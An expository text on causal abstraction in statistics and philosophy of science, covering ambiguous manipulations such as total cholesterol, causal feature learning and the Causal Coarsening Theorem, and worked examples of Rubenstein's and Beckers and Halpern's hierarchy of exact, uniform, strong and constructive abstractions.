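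Observational data may not reveal this. If everyone had the same HDL and the other influences were unrelated to LDL, the average risk score would rise by exactly 2 points for each extra unit of total cholesterol. The data would fit a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, but that model would wrongly predict the effect of diet B.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) report in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that researchers reached conflicting results when they assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol. Some researchers found that raising it reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the use of total cholesterol as the variable, because the diets changed LDL and HDL in different proportions.

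### Ambiguous manipulations

The example comes from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). They call manipulating a variable ambiguous when its value doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes. In their hypothetical version, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, and the two are independent.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
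|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the patient's chance of heart disease becomes either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how the doctor does it. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so the same instruction can help or harm. Among people who already have medium total cholesterol, the rate is about 0.61 because most of them have high LDL, but this figure is wrong for both methods.

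Spirtes and Scheines suggest three ways to answer what the manipulation does. We can give the whole range of effects, assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out the manipulation, or say that we can't tell. They warn against giving just one of the possible figures, although a randomized trial would do that. If every patient takes the same drug, the trial measures the effect of that drug's particular mix of changes. The results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the heart.

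Ignoring the ambiguity can also lead to false conclusions from observational data. In the same example, high HDL raises the chance of a second disease from 0.2 to 0.9. Using a standard method of causal inference, which assumes that manipulations are unambiguous, we would conclude that changing total cholesterol has no effect on this disease. But a drug that raises total cholesterol by raising HDL would make the disease far more common. Once we allow for ambiguity, the method can't determine whether there is an effect.

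### Conditional irrelevance

Spirtes and Scheines then change the figures so that the chance of heart disease is 0.1 when total cholesterol is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high, whatever the mix of LDL and HDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on the second disease is still ambiguous because that disease depends on HDL alone. So a coarse variable can have a definite effect on one variable and an ambiguous effect on another.

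The new figures satisfy a condition that the old ones don't. The philosopher James Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, calls it conditional irrelevance and considers it central to how far coarse-level explanations can stand on their own. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea that the fine details do matter, but some of them make no further difference once we take the coarse facts as given. With the new figures, LDL and HDL affect heart disease only through their total.

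We can write the condition for an effect Y and a coarse-graining map τ, the function that sends each fine-grained state to a coarse one:

if τ(x) = τ(x′), then P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | do(x′)).

In this causal counterpart of strong lumpability, any two states in a cell must have the same effect on Y when someone sets them.

The condition is demanding because it requires different causes to have exactly equal effects. Spirtes and Scheines point out that it conflicts with faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference. Under faithfulness, two variables are independent only when the pattern of causal links makes them so, not because particular numbers happen to match. Total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease only if the numbers do match, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax the assumption.

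### Grouping states by their effects

Instead of testing a concept that people already have, we can use the condition to construct one. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed a method for this called causal feature learning. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define two partitions of the states x of a possible cause:

- **The observational partition** puts x and x′ in the same cell when P(Y | x) = P(Y | x′).
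- **The causal partition** puts them in the same cell when P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | do(x′)).

A barometer's readings help predict the weather, so different readings can fall in different cells of the observational partition. But moving the needle doesn't change the weather, so the causal partition has only one cell. If Y is instead whether someone packs an umbrella, the causal partition can have more cells, because people act on what they read.

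The method builds on research into causal states, which concerns only prediction. Chalupka and colleagues add interventions because two variables with a hidden common cause can predict each other even if neither causes the other. They note that Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi's 2013 work on causal emergence avoids this problem by assuming that all the data come from interventions.

Their main example uses black-and-white images. One hidden fair coin decides whether an image contains a vertical bar, and a second decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. A viewer's response becomes more likely if the image has a horizontal bar, and also if the first coin comes up heads. Both bars therefore help predict the response. But drawing a vertical bar on an image doesn't change the coin, so it doesn't make the response more likely. The observational partition has four cells, one for each combination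 of bars, and the causal partition has two, for images with and without a horizontal bar.

Setting the coarse cause to some value now means changing the image to any image in the corresponding cell, since they all have the same effect. The manipulation is unambiguous because we constructed the concept by grouping images with the same effect, whereas people chose the concept of total cholesterol before anyone checked its effects.

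The same authors extended the method to unknown effects in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015). Two effects go in the same cell if they are as probable as each other under every setting of the cause. They tested this on a simulation of 100 neurons. An image of a horizontal bar made half the neurons fire together in a pulse 80 per cent of the time, and an image of a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a rhythm, also 80 per cent of the time. The other neurons fell into a strong rhythm of their own half the time, whatever the image. Sorting the recordings by appearance would have split every true group in two because of this irrelevant rhythm. The algorithm instead compared how probable each recording was after each image, and found the right groups: pulse, rhythm, both and neither.

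### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Experiments are often expensive, so it would help if observations could narrow down the causal partition. A made-up example shows when they can. Farmers choose between three sprays, A, B and C. Half of the farms have good soil, but the researchers can't tell which. Sprays A and B contain the same ingredient. With either, the chance of a good crop is 0.8 on good soil and 0.4 on poor soil. With spray C, the chances are 0.6 and 0.2. Farmers with good soil tend to choose A, and those with poor soil tend to choose B.

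| Spray | Share of its users with good soil | P(good crop \| spray) | P(good crop \| do(spray)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The third column averages over the soils of the farmers who chose each spray. The last column averages over all farms, because an experimenter would assign sprays without regard to soil. The observational partition separates all three sprays, while the causal partition is {A,B}, {C}, so the observational partition refines the causal one. It keeps every difference in effect, but its distinction between A and B comes only from the soil.

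The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that, among models with a given causal partition, the observational partition refines the causal one in "almost all" cases, meaning all except a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a line has no area.

The theorem allows for hidden common causes, but it assumes that the states and the hidden variables have finitely many values. It also assumes that the effect comes after the state and is not part of it, so the effect can't cause the state, and that an intervention changes the state without changing the hidden variables. According to *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025), the theorem extends to continuous variables if we sort their values into bins.

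The proof starts with two states that have different effects. They look alike in the observational data only if the probabilities in the model satisfy a polynomial equation. Chalupka and colleagues show that some probabilities don't satisfy it, and a polynomial equation that sometimes fails can hold only on a set of measure zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of states, the exceptions together also have measure zero.

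The sprays become an exception if farmers' habits change so that 3/4 of C's users have good soil, while the shares for A and B stay the same. C's users now get a good crop with probability 0.5, the same as B's users. The observational partition becomes {A}, {B,C}, but the causal partition is still {A,B}, {C}, so neither refines the other. If the share for C were even slightly different from 3/4, the tie would disappear.

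The 2014 paper's version of the theorem instead fixes the observational partition and claims that almost all models with that partition have a coarser causal one. This can't be right in general. If we require B and C to be in the same observational class, almost every choice of the remaining probabilities still gives them different effects, so the causal partition separates them and isn't coarser. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* attributes a better version to a 2017 paper by Chalupka and colleagues, which fixes the causal partition and a second partition based on how the hidden variables affect the probability of each state.

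If the theorem applies, researchers need only one experiment for each cell of the observational partition, because all the states in a cell have the same effect. In the bars example, four experiments would be enough, however many images there are.

"Almost all" describes the space of possible probabilities, not how real ones arise. If farmers noticed that C was weaker and kept it for their best land until its crops looked as good as B's, their choices would produce the tie. Small samples cause a similar problem, because they make 0.50 and 0.51 hard to tell apart, and near-ties do not have measure zero.

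### Exact transformations

Causal feature learning deals with one cause and one effect. To compare whole causal models, Rubenstein and colleagues define an exact transformation, which has four ingredients:

1. **Allowed interventions.** Each model comes with a list of the interventions we want to consider, including doing nothing. The list need not contain every intervention that we could write down.
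2. **A natural order.** Intervention i comes before intervention j, written i ≤ j, if j sets every variable that i sets, to the same values, and possibly sets others too. So do(A = 0) ≤ do(A = 0, B = 0), and doing nothing comes before everything.
3. **A coarse-graining map τ.** It sends each fine-grained state to a coarse state.
4. **An intervention map ω.** It sends each allowed fine-grained intervention to an allowed coarse one. It must be surjective, meaning that every allowed coarse intervention has at least one fine-grained counterpart. It must also preserve order, so that if i ≤ j then ω(i) ≤ ω(j).

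The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine-grained model if, for every allowed fine-grained intervention i,

τ(P_fine^do(i)) = P_coarse^do(ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene in the fine-grained model, find the probabilities of its states, and add up the probabilities of the states that τ sends to the same coarse state. On the right, we translate the intervention first, then find the probabilities in the coarse model.

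*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates this with an election. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The coarse model records only how many votes each group casts for the proposal and which side wins. If the allowed interventions are to run or withhold advertisements, ω leaves them unchanged and the transformation is exact. If we could also force the third voter to vote yes, it is unclear what ω should map that intervention to, because it changes the likely total of the voter's group without fixing it, whereas a coarse intervention on the total would set it to a specific value.

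### What each condition prevents

The equation rules out total cholesterol. In Spirtes and Scheines's original figures, two interventions on HDL and LDL make total cholesterol medium, but the probability of heart disease is 0.1 after one and 0.8 after the other. Because both interventions fix total cholesterol and leave heart disease uncertain, both must correspond to the same coarse intervention, which sets total cholesterol to medium and leaves heart disease alone. The coarse model gives only one probability of heart disease under that intervention, so it can't match both. So no coarse model with only total cholesterol and heart disease as variables is an exact transformation.

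The equation has to hold for every allowed intervention because a model that matches only the undisturbed system may reverse cause and effect. For example, in such a model, a window breaking might cause Suzy to throw a stone.

Surjectivity requires every intervention in the coarse model to correspond to at least one in the finer model. Without this requirement, a coarse model of a gas could include the intervention "set the temperature to −300 °C", which is below absolute zero, and predict any result for it.

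Rubenstein and colleagues give two examples of why ω must preserve order, which we can retell with a heater and a cooler. Suppose the heater's output varies at random and the cooler always cancels it exactly. The coarse variable is net heating, and the allowed interventions are to do nothing, switch off the cooler, or switch off both machines. Net heating is zero if we do nothing or switch off both, and varies at random if we switch off only the cooler.

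A coarse model might let net heating vary at random by itself and allow only one intervention, setting it to zero. If ω sends both "do nothing" and "switch off both" to "set net heating to zero", and sends "switch off the cooler" to "do nothing", the equation holds in all three cases. But the coarse model then describes an untouched room as one in which somebody has intervened, and a room whose cooler has been switched off as untouched. Requiring ω to preserve order prevents this. Doing nothing comes before everything else in the fine-grained model, so its image must come before everything else in the coarse one, which means ω must send "do nothing" to "do nothing".

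In the other example, the heater has a constant output of 1 and the cooler's output is random. Switching off the cooler sets net heating to 1, and switching off both machines sets it to 0. ω can now map doing nothing to doing nothing, and the equation still holds. But someone can switch off the cooler and then also the heater, whereas the coarse model can't have net heating set to both 1 and 0. Rubenstein and colleagues reject this transformation because the two models differ in which interventions can be combined.

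This may seem too strict, since the coarse model predicts the right probabilities in every case and a person can surely change net heating twice. We would have to remove one of the two interventions from the list before the transformation counted as exact under their definition. The definition can also be too lenient, since Beckers and Halpern show that some pairs of unrelated models satisfy it.

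### Intervening and coarse-graining in either order

Suppose i ≤ j, so we can perform i first and then add the rest of j. An exact transformation gives the following grid.

| | No intervention | After i | After going on to j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained model | P_fine | P_fine^do(i) | P_fine^do(j) |
| Coarse model | P_coarse | P_coarse^do(ω(i)) | P_coarse^do(ω(j)) |

We move right by intervening and down by applying τ. The diagram commutes, which means that every route from one entry to another gives the same result. The equation ensures that each entry in the bottom row is the coarse-grained version of the one above it. Because ω preserves order, we can also move right in the bottom row.

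For example, we could predict how heating a gas changes its pressure by working out the new motion of every molecule and then computing the pressure. If the transformation is exact, the coarse model gives the same answer directly. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that we can then treat the coarse variables as causes in their own right, and that statements such as "raising temperature increases pressure" make sense only in that case.

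Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, still require intervening and transforming to commute, but let the map between the models be random. One fine-grained state can lead to several coarse states with different probabilities, as with a noisy thermometer.

Exact transformations also compose. Suppose τ₁ and ω₁ take a model of molecules to a model of small regions of a gas, and τ₂ and ω₂ take the model of regions to a model of the whole gas. If both steps are exact, then for every allowed intervention i on the molecules,

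τ₂(τ₁(P_molecules^do(i))) = τ₂(P_regions^do(ω₁(i))) = P_gas^do(ω₂(ω₁(i))).

Each equality holds because the corresponding step is exact. Composing two surjective, order-preserving maps gives another surjective, order-preserving map, so the direct step from molecules to the whole gas is also exact. We can therefore check a long chain of models one step at a time, provided that each intermediate model has the same allowed interventions in the steps before and after it.

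### When averages keep their effects

Scientists often summarize many variables by their average, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove a theorem about when this is safe. Take two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two effects:

Y₁ = X₁ + 2X₂
Y₂ = 2X₁ + X₂

In matrix form, Y = AX with A = [[1,2],[2,1]]. Each column of A contains the effects of one cause. Both columns add up to 3, so the mean of Y is (3X₁ + 3X₂)/2, which is 3 times the mean of X. We therefore need only the mean of X to predict the mean of Y.

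If the second equation is instead Y₂ = 2X₁ + 3X₂, then A = [[1,2],[2,3]]. The columns add up to 3 and 5, so the mean of Y is (3X₁ + 5X₂)/2. Three interventions that all set the mean of X to 1 now have different effects.

| X₁, X₂ | Mean of X | Mean of Y if A = [[1,2],[2,1]] | Mean of Y if A = [[1,2],[2,3]] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The theorem covers any number of causes n and effects m, with random noise added to each. If every column of the matrix adds up to the same number a, then averaging the causes and averaging the effects gives an exact transformation, in which

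mean of Y = (a × n / m) × mean of X + average noise.

In the example, a = 3 and n = m = 2, so the slope is 3. Rubenstein and colleagues print the slope as a/m, which would give 1.5 here. Beckers and Halpern restate the theorem with the correct slope.

A column's sum is the total effect of one cause on all the effects. The condition therefore requires every cause to have the same total effect, although causes can distribute it differently among the effects. This is conditional irrelevance again, since it must not matter which cause contributes to the mean. In the total cholesterol example, there are two causes, LDL and HDL, and one effect, risk, so the two columns are just the invented coefficients 2 and −1. Because these differ, total cholesterol is not enough to predict the risk.

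When the average fails, another coarse variable may work. With A = [[1,2],[2,3]], any two settings of the causes with the same value of 3X₁ + 5X₂ have the same effect on the mean of Y. Causal feature learning would group the settings by this value. People might have no name for this variable, and it would not work if the effect of interest were Y₁ alone, which depends on X₁ + 2X₂.

The theorem also limits us to interventions that set all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. We can't set X₁ alone, because the mean of X would still vary with X₂, and no coarse intervention would match this. Setting the mean would fix it at one value, and doing nothing would normally give it a different distribution from the one it has when X₁ is set.

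### Dropping variables and waiting for equilibrium

Rubenstein and colleagues use exact transformations for two other common simplifications, the first of which is leaving variables out. We can always drop a variable that affects nothing else in the model. In a model without causal loops, we can also drop a variable that no allowed intervention sets, by substituting its equation into the equations of the variables it affects. For example, if Suzy's throw makes a stone fly and the flying stone breaks the window, we can drop the flight as long as nobody intervenes on it.

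If we drop a common cause of two variables from a model, they remain correlated, but the new model doesn't include the reason. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore let the outside influences on different variables depend on each other, which many definitions of causal models forbid.

Coarse-graining a common cause can have the same result. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, imagines a cause X that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and two effects that both copy it. Suppose the coarse model records only whether X is at most 40. If it is, the chance that the first effect is 10 is 1/40. But if we also learn that the second effect is 10, the first is certain to be 10. The coarse value of X therefore leaves most of the agreement between the effects unexplained, although the exact value explains it fully.

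The other simplification is to replace a process by the state in which it settles. Suppose the temperature of each of two rooms at the next step is half the other room's present temperature plus 10 degrees. Both rooms settle at 20 degrees. If someone holds the first room at 24 degrees for good, the second settles at 22. The coarse model has one equation for each room:

first = 0.5 × second + 10
second = 0.5 × first + 10

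If we replace the first equation with "first = 24", the second gives 22, which matches the full process. The theorem covers linear processes of this kind that always settle, provided outside influences stay constant over time and interventions hold a variable fixed throughout.

The two equations form a loop because each room's temperature depends on the other's. Such loops are puzzling if we read the equations as a sequence of events, because neither temperature can come first. The step-by-step process gives the coarse loop a clear meaning, because in that process each temperature depends only on earlier ones.

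### Concepts without an agreed map

We can test for an exact transformation only if we have a map τ. Beckers argues that many everyday concepts, such as "civil war", "inflation" and "being grateful", have no such map. These concepts can play a role in causal explanations, but their users have never decided exactly how the concepts relate to a fine-grained description of the world. On this view, more research into the fine-grained facts would not reveal the map, because none exists yet.

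Even with a map, a coarse intervention is an either-or: "set total cholesterol to medium" means "raise HDL and lower LDL, or raise LDL and lower HDL". When these versions have different effects, the effect of the coarse intervention depends on how likely each version is. With Spirtes and Scheines's original figures, if the version with high LDL has probability q, the chance of heart disease is 0.1 + 0.7q, which can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. Beckers cites Judea Pearl's conclusion that, for either-or interventions within a single model, precise values always depend on ad hoc assumptions. An exact transformation needs no such assumptions, because all versions of a coarse intervention have the same coarse effects. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest requiring only that these effects be approximately equal.

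Someone has to choose a map before applying any of these tests to a concept like inflation. Statisticians do this when they pick a basket of goods and track its price. The test then applies to their price index, and another basket could give a different result.

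## Stricter definitions: from uniform transformation to constructive abstraction

Even with an agreed map τ, some pairs of unrelated models satisfy the definition of an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern therefore proposed four stricter definitions, each adding requirements to the one before it.

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Intervening and coarse-graining give the same probabilities in either order |
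| Uniform transformation | The coarse model can match the fine-grained one whatever the probabilities of outside influences |
| τ-abstraction | Every coarse state comes from some fine-grained state, and τ determines ω |
| Strong abstraction | Every coarse intervention has a fine-grained counterpart |
| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable depends on its own separate group of fine-grained variables |

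### Unrelated models

Suppose one model contains a switch and a lamp, and the lamp is on exactly when the switch is on. Another contains the Moon and the tide, and in this simplified model the tide is high exactly when the Moon is overhead. The only allowed intervention in either model is to do nothing. The switch is certain to be on, and the Moon is certain to be overhead.

Let τ send every state of the lamp model to "Moon overhead, tide high". The coarse-grained lamp model then gives that state probability 1, as does the Moon model. The Moon model is therefore an exact transformation of the lamp model, and a similar map in the other direction makes the lamp model an exact transformation of the Moon model.

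Beckers and Halpern give the general form of this example and explain that the equation barely constrains the coarse model when few interventions are allowed or few situations have positive probability. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another odd case, in which a transformation is still exact even though the causal link between two coarse variables is gone.

### Matching in every context

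A model's exogenous variables are the influences from outside it, such as whatever makes someone flip the switch. A context is one complete setting of these variables. In the models considered here, a context and an intervention together determine the state, so all the uncertainty is about the context.

The coarse model is a uniform transformation of the fine-grained one if, for every probability distribution over fine-grained contexts, some distribution over coarse contexts makes the transformation exact. The maps τ and ω must be the same for every distribution.

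Suppose a coarse model also has a switch and a lamp, but its lamp is always on, and τ leaves every state unchanged. If the switch is certain to be on and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, the transformation is exact. It is not uniform, because when the switch is certain to be off, the fine-grained lamp is off, but the coarse lamp is on under every distribution over coarse contexts.

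Beckers and Halpern prove that a transformation is uniform exactly when there is a function τ_U from fine-grained contexts to coarse ones such that, for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_fine(u, i)) = M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

Here M(u, i) is the state that a model reaches in context u after intervention i. The two models must therefore match in each context separately, so a convenient choice of probabilities can't make differing models match.

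We can show that a uniform transformation has such a function by giving a single context u probability 1. The fine-grained state after each intervention is then certain, so the coarse state must be certain too. If the allowed interventions are countable, some coarse context gives the right state after all of them, and τ_U can send u to that context. Conversely, given τ_U, we can make the transformation exact by giving each coarse context the total probability of the fine-grained contexts that τ_U sends to it.

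This definition does not exclude Beckers and Halpern's pair of unrelated models, although they say it does. In the example above, if τ_U sends every context of the lamp model to the context in which the Moon is overhead, both sides of the equation are always "Moon overhead, tide high", so the equation holds. Excluding this pair requires a further condition on τ.

### Why τ should determine ω

Two more examples show what uniform transformations still allow. In the first example, each model has two lamps. In model 1 the second lamp copies the first, and in model 2 the lamps are independent. The allowed interventions in model 1 set the first lamp on or off, while the allowed interventions in model 2 set both lamps on or both off.

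Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω map "set the first lamp on" to "set both lamps on", and likewise for off. After any allowed intervention, the two lamps match in both models. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, although only one has a causal link between the lamps. The fault lies in ω, because if τ changes nothing, ω should also leave an intervention on only the first lamp unchanged.

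In the second example, we add a variable X* to any model and let it affect all the others. When X* is 1, the original equations hold. When X* is 0, the equations can be anything, so pressing a switch might turn a lamp off. The map τ sends each original state to the same state with X* = 1. The enlarged model is then a uniform transformation of the original, because no allowed intervention leads to X* = 0. But the enlarged model, which is supposed to be the coarser one, contains invented detail that the fine-grained model lacks.

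To exclude the second example, Beckers and Halpern require τ to be surjective, so every coarse state must come from at least one fine-grained state. (Exact transformations already required ω, but not τ, to be surjective.) This also excludes the lamp and the Moon, because τ sent every state of the lamp model to just one of the Moon model's states. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, consider surjectivity essential to any abstraction, whether or not it concerns causes.

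To exclude the first example, Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ. Take an intervention do(X = x), where X can stand for several variables at once, and consider every fine-grained state in which X has the value x. This includes combinations of values that the model's equations would never produce. Apply τ to all these states. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which some coarse variables Y have the values y, then

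ω_τ(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y).

If the result doesn't have this form, do(X = x) has no coarse counterpart and ω_τ is undefined for it. In the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL are each low or high, and the coarse model contains only total cholesterol and heart disease.

| Fine-grained intervention | Coarse states compatible with it | Coarse counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | All | Do nothing |
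| Set LDL high and HDL low | Total is medium, with or without heart disease | Set total to medium |
| Set LDL high | Total is medium or high, with or without heart disease | None |

For the two pairs of lamps, ω_τ now maps every intervention to itself. If we set only the first lamp, the second lamp follows it in model 1 but is unaffected in model 2, so neither model matches the other.

The induced map also preserves order automatically, so we no longer need to require this separately. If intervention j sets everything that i sets and possibly more, every state compatible with j is also compatible with i, and this remains true after we apply τ.

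A coarse model, with its list of allowed interventions, is a τ-abstraction of a fine-grained one when three conditions hold:

- τ is surjective.
- There is a surjective function τ_U on contexts that satisfies the equation above, with ω_τ in place of ω.
- The allowed coarse interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed fine-grained ones.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* identifies τ_U as the main constraint that τ-abstraction adds to exact transformations. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) starts from τ-abstraction because exact transformation is "arguably too flexible".

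### Strong abstraction and kinetic energy

A τ-abstraction can still allow only a few interventions. Strong abstraction removes that freedom by requiring that every possible intervention in the coarse model have a fine-grained counterpart, and that the two models match for every fine-grained intervention that has a coarse counterpart.

Beckers and Halpern test this on an object in the Earth's gravity. The fine-grained model records the object's mass m, speed v and height h, which don't affect one another. The coarse model records the object's kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. A 1-kilogram object moving at 2 metres per second at a height of 1 metre has 2 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 joules of potential energy.

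An intervention that sets the mass to 3 kilograms is compatible with every pair of energies, since the speed and height could be anything. Its coarse counterpart is therefore to do nothing. But if the speed and height stay the same, tripling the mass triples both energies, to 6 and 29.43 joules. Doing nothing in the coarse model leaves the energies unchanged, so the coarse model is not a strong abstraction.

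The example meets the first demand, although Beckers and Halpern say it fails both. Setting the mass to 1 kilogram and the speed to 2 metres per second fixes the kinetic energy at 2 joules and is compatible with any potential energy, so it is a counterpart of setting the kinetic energy alone. But it can also change the potential energy. If the object's mass was 3 kilograms before, its potential energy falls by two thirds, whereas in the coarse model it stays the same.

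A physicist who wanted to change only the kinetic energy would leave the mass unchanged and choose a speed to suit it. That isn't an intervention in the sense used here, because the chosen speed depends on the mass instead of being a fixed value.

Kinetic energy is a legitimate concept, and the problem here lies mostly with the requirement. The induced map treats an intervention that leaves every energy possible as if it left the actual energy unchanged. Averages have the same problem when the variables can take any real value. Setting X₁ to 5 leaves every mean of X₁ and X₂ possible, because X₂ could be anything, so the coarse counterpart is again to do nothing, although the mean usually changes. Beckers and Halpern count the averages from Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem as a strong abstraction, but their own definition rules this out. If X₁ and X₂ could only lie between 0 and 1, setting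 one of them would rule out some means, so the intervention would have no counterpart and the problem would disappear, but whether a concept passes shouldn't depend on the range of the underlying variables.

Still, the failure shows that knowing an object's two energies isn't enough to predict the effect of setting its mass. Two objects can have the same energies but different masses, for example 1 and 2 kilograms. If we set both masses to 3 kilograms, the first object's energies triple and the second's grow by only half. Similarly, someone who knows only total cholesterol can't predict the effect of a diet.

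Beckers and Halpern solve this by allowing only two kinds of fine-grained intervention, doing nothing and setting mass, speed and height all at once. The coarse model is then a τ-abstraction in which we can set the two energies together but not separately.

### Counting pixels in overlapping halves

In another example, the fine-grained model is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. The coarse model records the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Each half has 5,000 pixels, and they share the 2,500 in the upper-left quarter, so the two counts can differ by at most 2,500. We should treat only the possible pairs of counts as coarse states, since otherwise τ would not be surjective.

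To set the upper count to 2,500 without intervening on the left count, we have to set every pixel in the upper half, including the quarter it shares with the left half. If we make 1,000 of the pixels in that quarter black, the left count must be between 1,000 and 3,500. But an upper count of 2,500 is compatible with any left count from 0 to 5,000. No fine-grained intervention leaves all those values open, so the coarse intervention has no counterpart and the abstraction is not strong. It is still a τ-abstraction if the only interventions we allow are doing nothing and setting every pixel in the upper and left halves, with or without other pixels.

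Each count is a sound concept on its own, since a coarse model with only the upper count or only the left count is a strong abstraction. A model with both counts rightly fails the test because we cannot always adjust them separately. Someone who used both as independent controls would sometimes request a combination that no image can have, such as 5,000 black pixels in the upper half and none in the left half.

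We can repair the model without losing either concept by counting the black pixels in the upper-left, upper-right and lower-left quarters. These three counts share no pixels, so we can set each one separately. Adding the first two gives the upper count, and adding the first and third gives the left count. Beckers and Halpern instead suggest a single count for the two halves together, which is also a strong abstraction, but we can't recover the two original counts from it.

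### Separate groups of variables

A third failure has a similar cause. Two rooms each have their own lamp, and a third lamp in the corridor lights both. The coarse model records only whether each room is lit. Every intervention on the coarse model has a counterpart on the lamps. For example, to make the first room dark and leave the second alone, we switch off the first room's lamp and the corridor lamp.

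But suppose we switch off only the corridor lamp. Either room could still be lit or dark, so the corresponding intervention in the coarse model is to do nothing, even though a room that depended on the corridor lamp has just gone dark. Beckers and Halpern give this example with abstract variables. They recover a τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that hold the shared variable at 0, which here means keeping the corridor lamp off.

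In all three examples, two coarse variables depend on the same fine-grained variable: the mass, a pixel in the shared quarter or the corridor lamp. Constructive abstraction forbids this. A strong abstraction is constructive if we can divide the fine-grained variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, and compute each coarse variable from its own group alone:

Y₁ = τ₁(Z₁), Y₂ = τ₂(Z₂), and so on,

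where Z₁ is the group for Y₁. There can also be one extra group of fine-grained variables that the coarse model ignores. This is a partition of the variables, whereas the partitions in the basic test divide the states.

The election with 99 voters is an example, because each vote total in the coarse model comes from its own group of 33 voters. To set the first total to 20, we can make any 20 voters in the first group vote yes and the other 13 vote no, without changing votes in the other groups. It doesn't matter which 20 we choose, because the result depends only on the totals.

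Forcing only the third voter to vote yes has no coarse counterpart under ω_τ, so the definition excludes this intervention and the coarse model still counts as a constructive abstraction. If the coarse variables were instead the number of yes votes among women and the number among people under 40, women under 40 would belong to both groups, which would cause the same problem as the shared quarter of the grid.

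Constructive abstraction also makes it easy to translate interventions from coarse to fine, because we set a coarse variable by setting all the fine variables in its group. Lorenz and Tull argue that this direction is more fundamental, although most definitions start from the fine-grained intervention.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that computer scientists have long used a special case, called abstract interpretation, to analyse programs. In this case, each coarse variable corresponds to a single fine-grained one. For example, we can replace every number in a program with its sign and work out that a negative number times a positive one is negative, without knowing either number.

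Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, but they think weaker relations suit some applications better. The energy example supports that view, because many quantities in physics depend on mass, and requiring each concept to have its own separate variables would exclude many pairs of useful concepts.

Lorenz and Tull define a stricter, "mechanism-level" version of constructive abstraction, which must also match each coarse equation with a part of the fine-grained model. Suppose a fine-grained variable Z has a constant value and affects both X and Y, and the coarse model leaves Z out. This can be a constructive abstraction, but the parts of the fine-grained model matched with the coarse equations for X and Y must both include the equation for Z. In the version for probabilistic models, no equation may appear twice, so the abstraction fails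 the stricter definition. Lorenz and Tull leave open how many of the constructive abstractions used in practice would meet it.

### Must a strong abstraction be constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps with "a few minor technical conditions" that they did not specify. The energy, pixel and lamp examples make this plausible, since in each a shared variable prevents the abstraction from being strong.

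*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves the conjecture when both models and τ are linear, meaning that they use only weighted sums. The proof also assumes that the effects of one variable along different causal routes never cancel out.

Without linearity, scrambling provides a counterexample. A switchboard connects two callers to two telephone lines, and each caller sends a message, 0 or 1. When the switchboard is straight, line 1 carries caller 1's message and line 2 carries caller 2's; when it is crossed, the messages swap lines. The coarse model contains only the message each caller sends and the message that arrives from that caller, and its equations set the second equal to the first. τ sets the message that arrives from caller 1 to the value on whichever line the switchboard connects to caller 1.

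We can check each kind of fine-grained intervention:

- **Setting a caller's message** sets the same message in the coarse model, where the arriving message copies it as before.
- **Setting only the switchboard** is compatible with any pair of arriving messages, so its coarse counterpart is to do nothing. Unlike setting the mass, it really does leave the coarse variables alone, because τ reads the other line when the switchboard changes.
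- **Setting the switchboard to straight and line 1 to 0** makes the message that arrives from caller 1 a 0 and leaves the other message alone. Every coarse intervention on the arriving messages has a counterpart like this.
- **Setting only one line** has no counterpart, because it could affect the message from either caller.
- **Setting both lines** but not the switchboard has a counterpart only if the lines carry the same message, in which case it sets both arriving messages.

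These interventions can be combined, and the two models still match in every context, so the abstraction is strong. But it is not constructive, because both arriving messages depend on the switchboard and on both lines.

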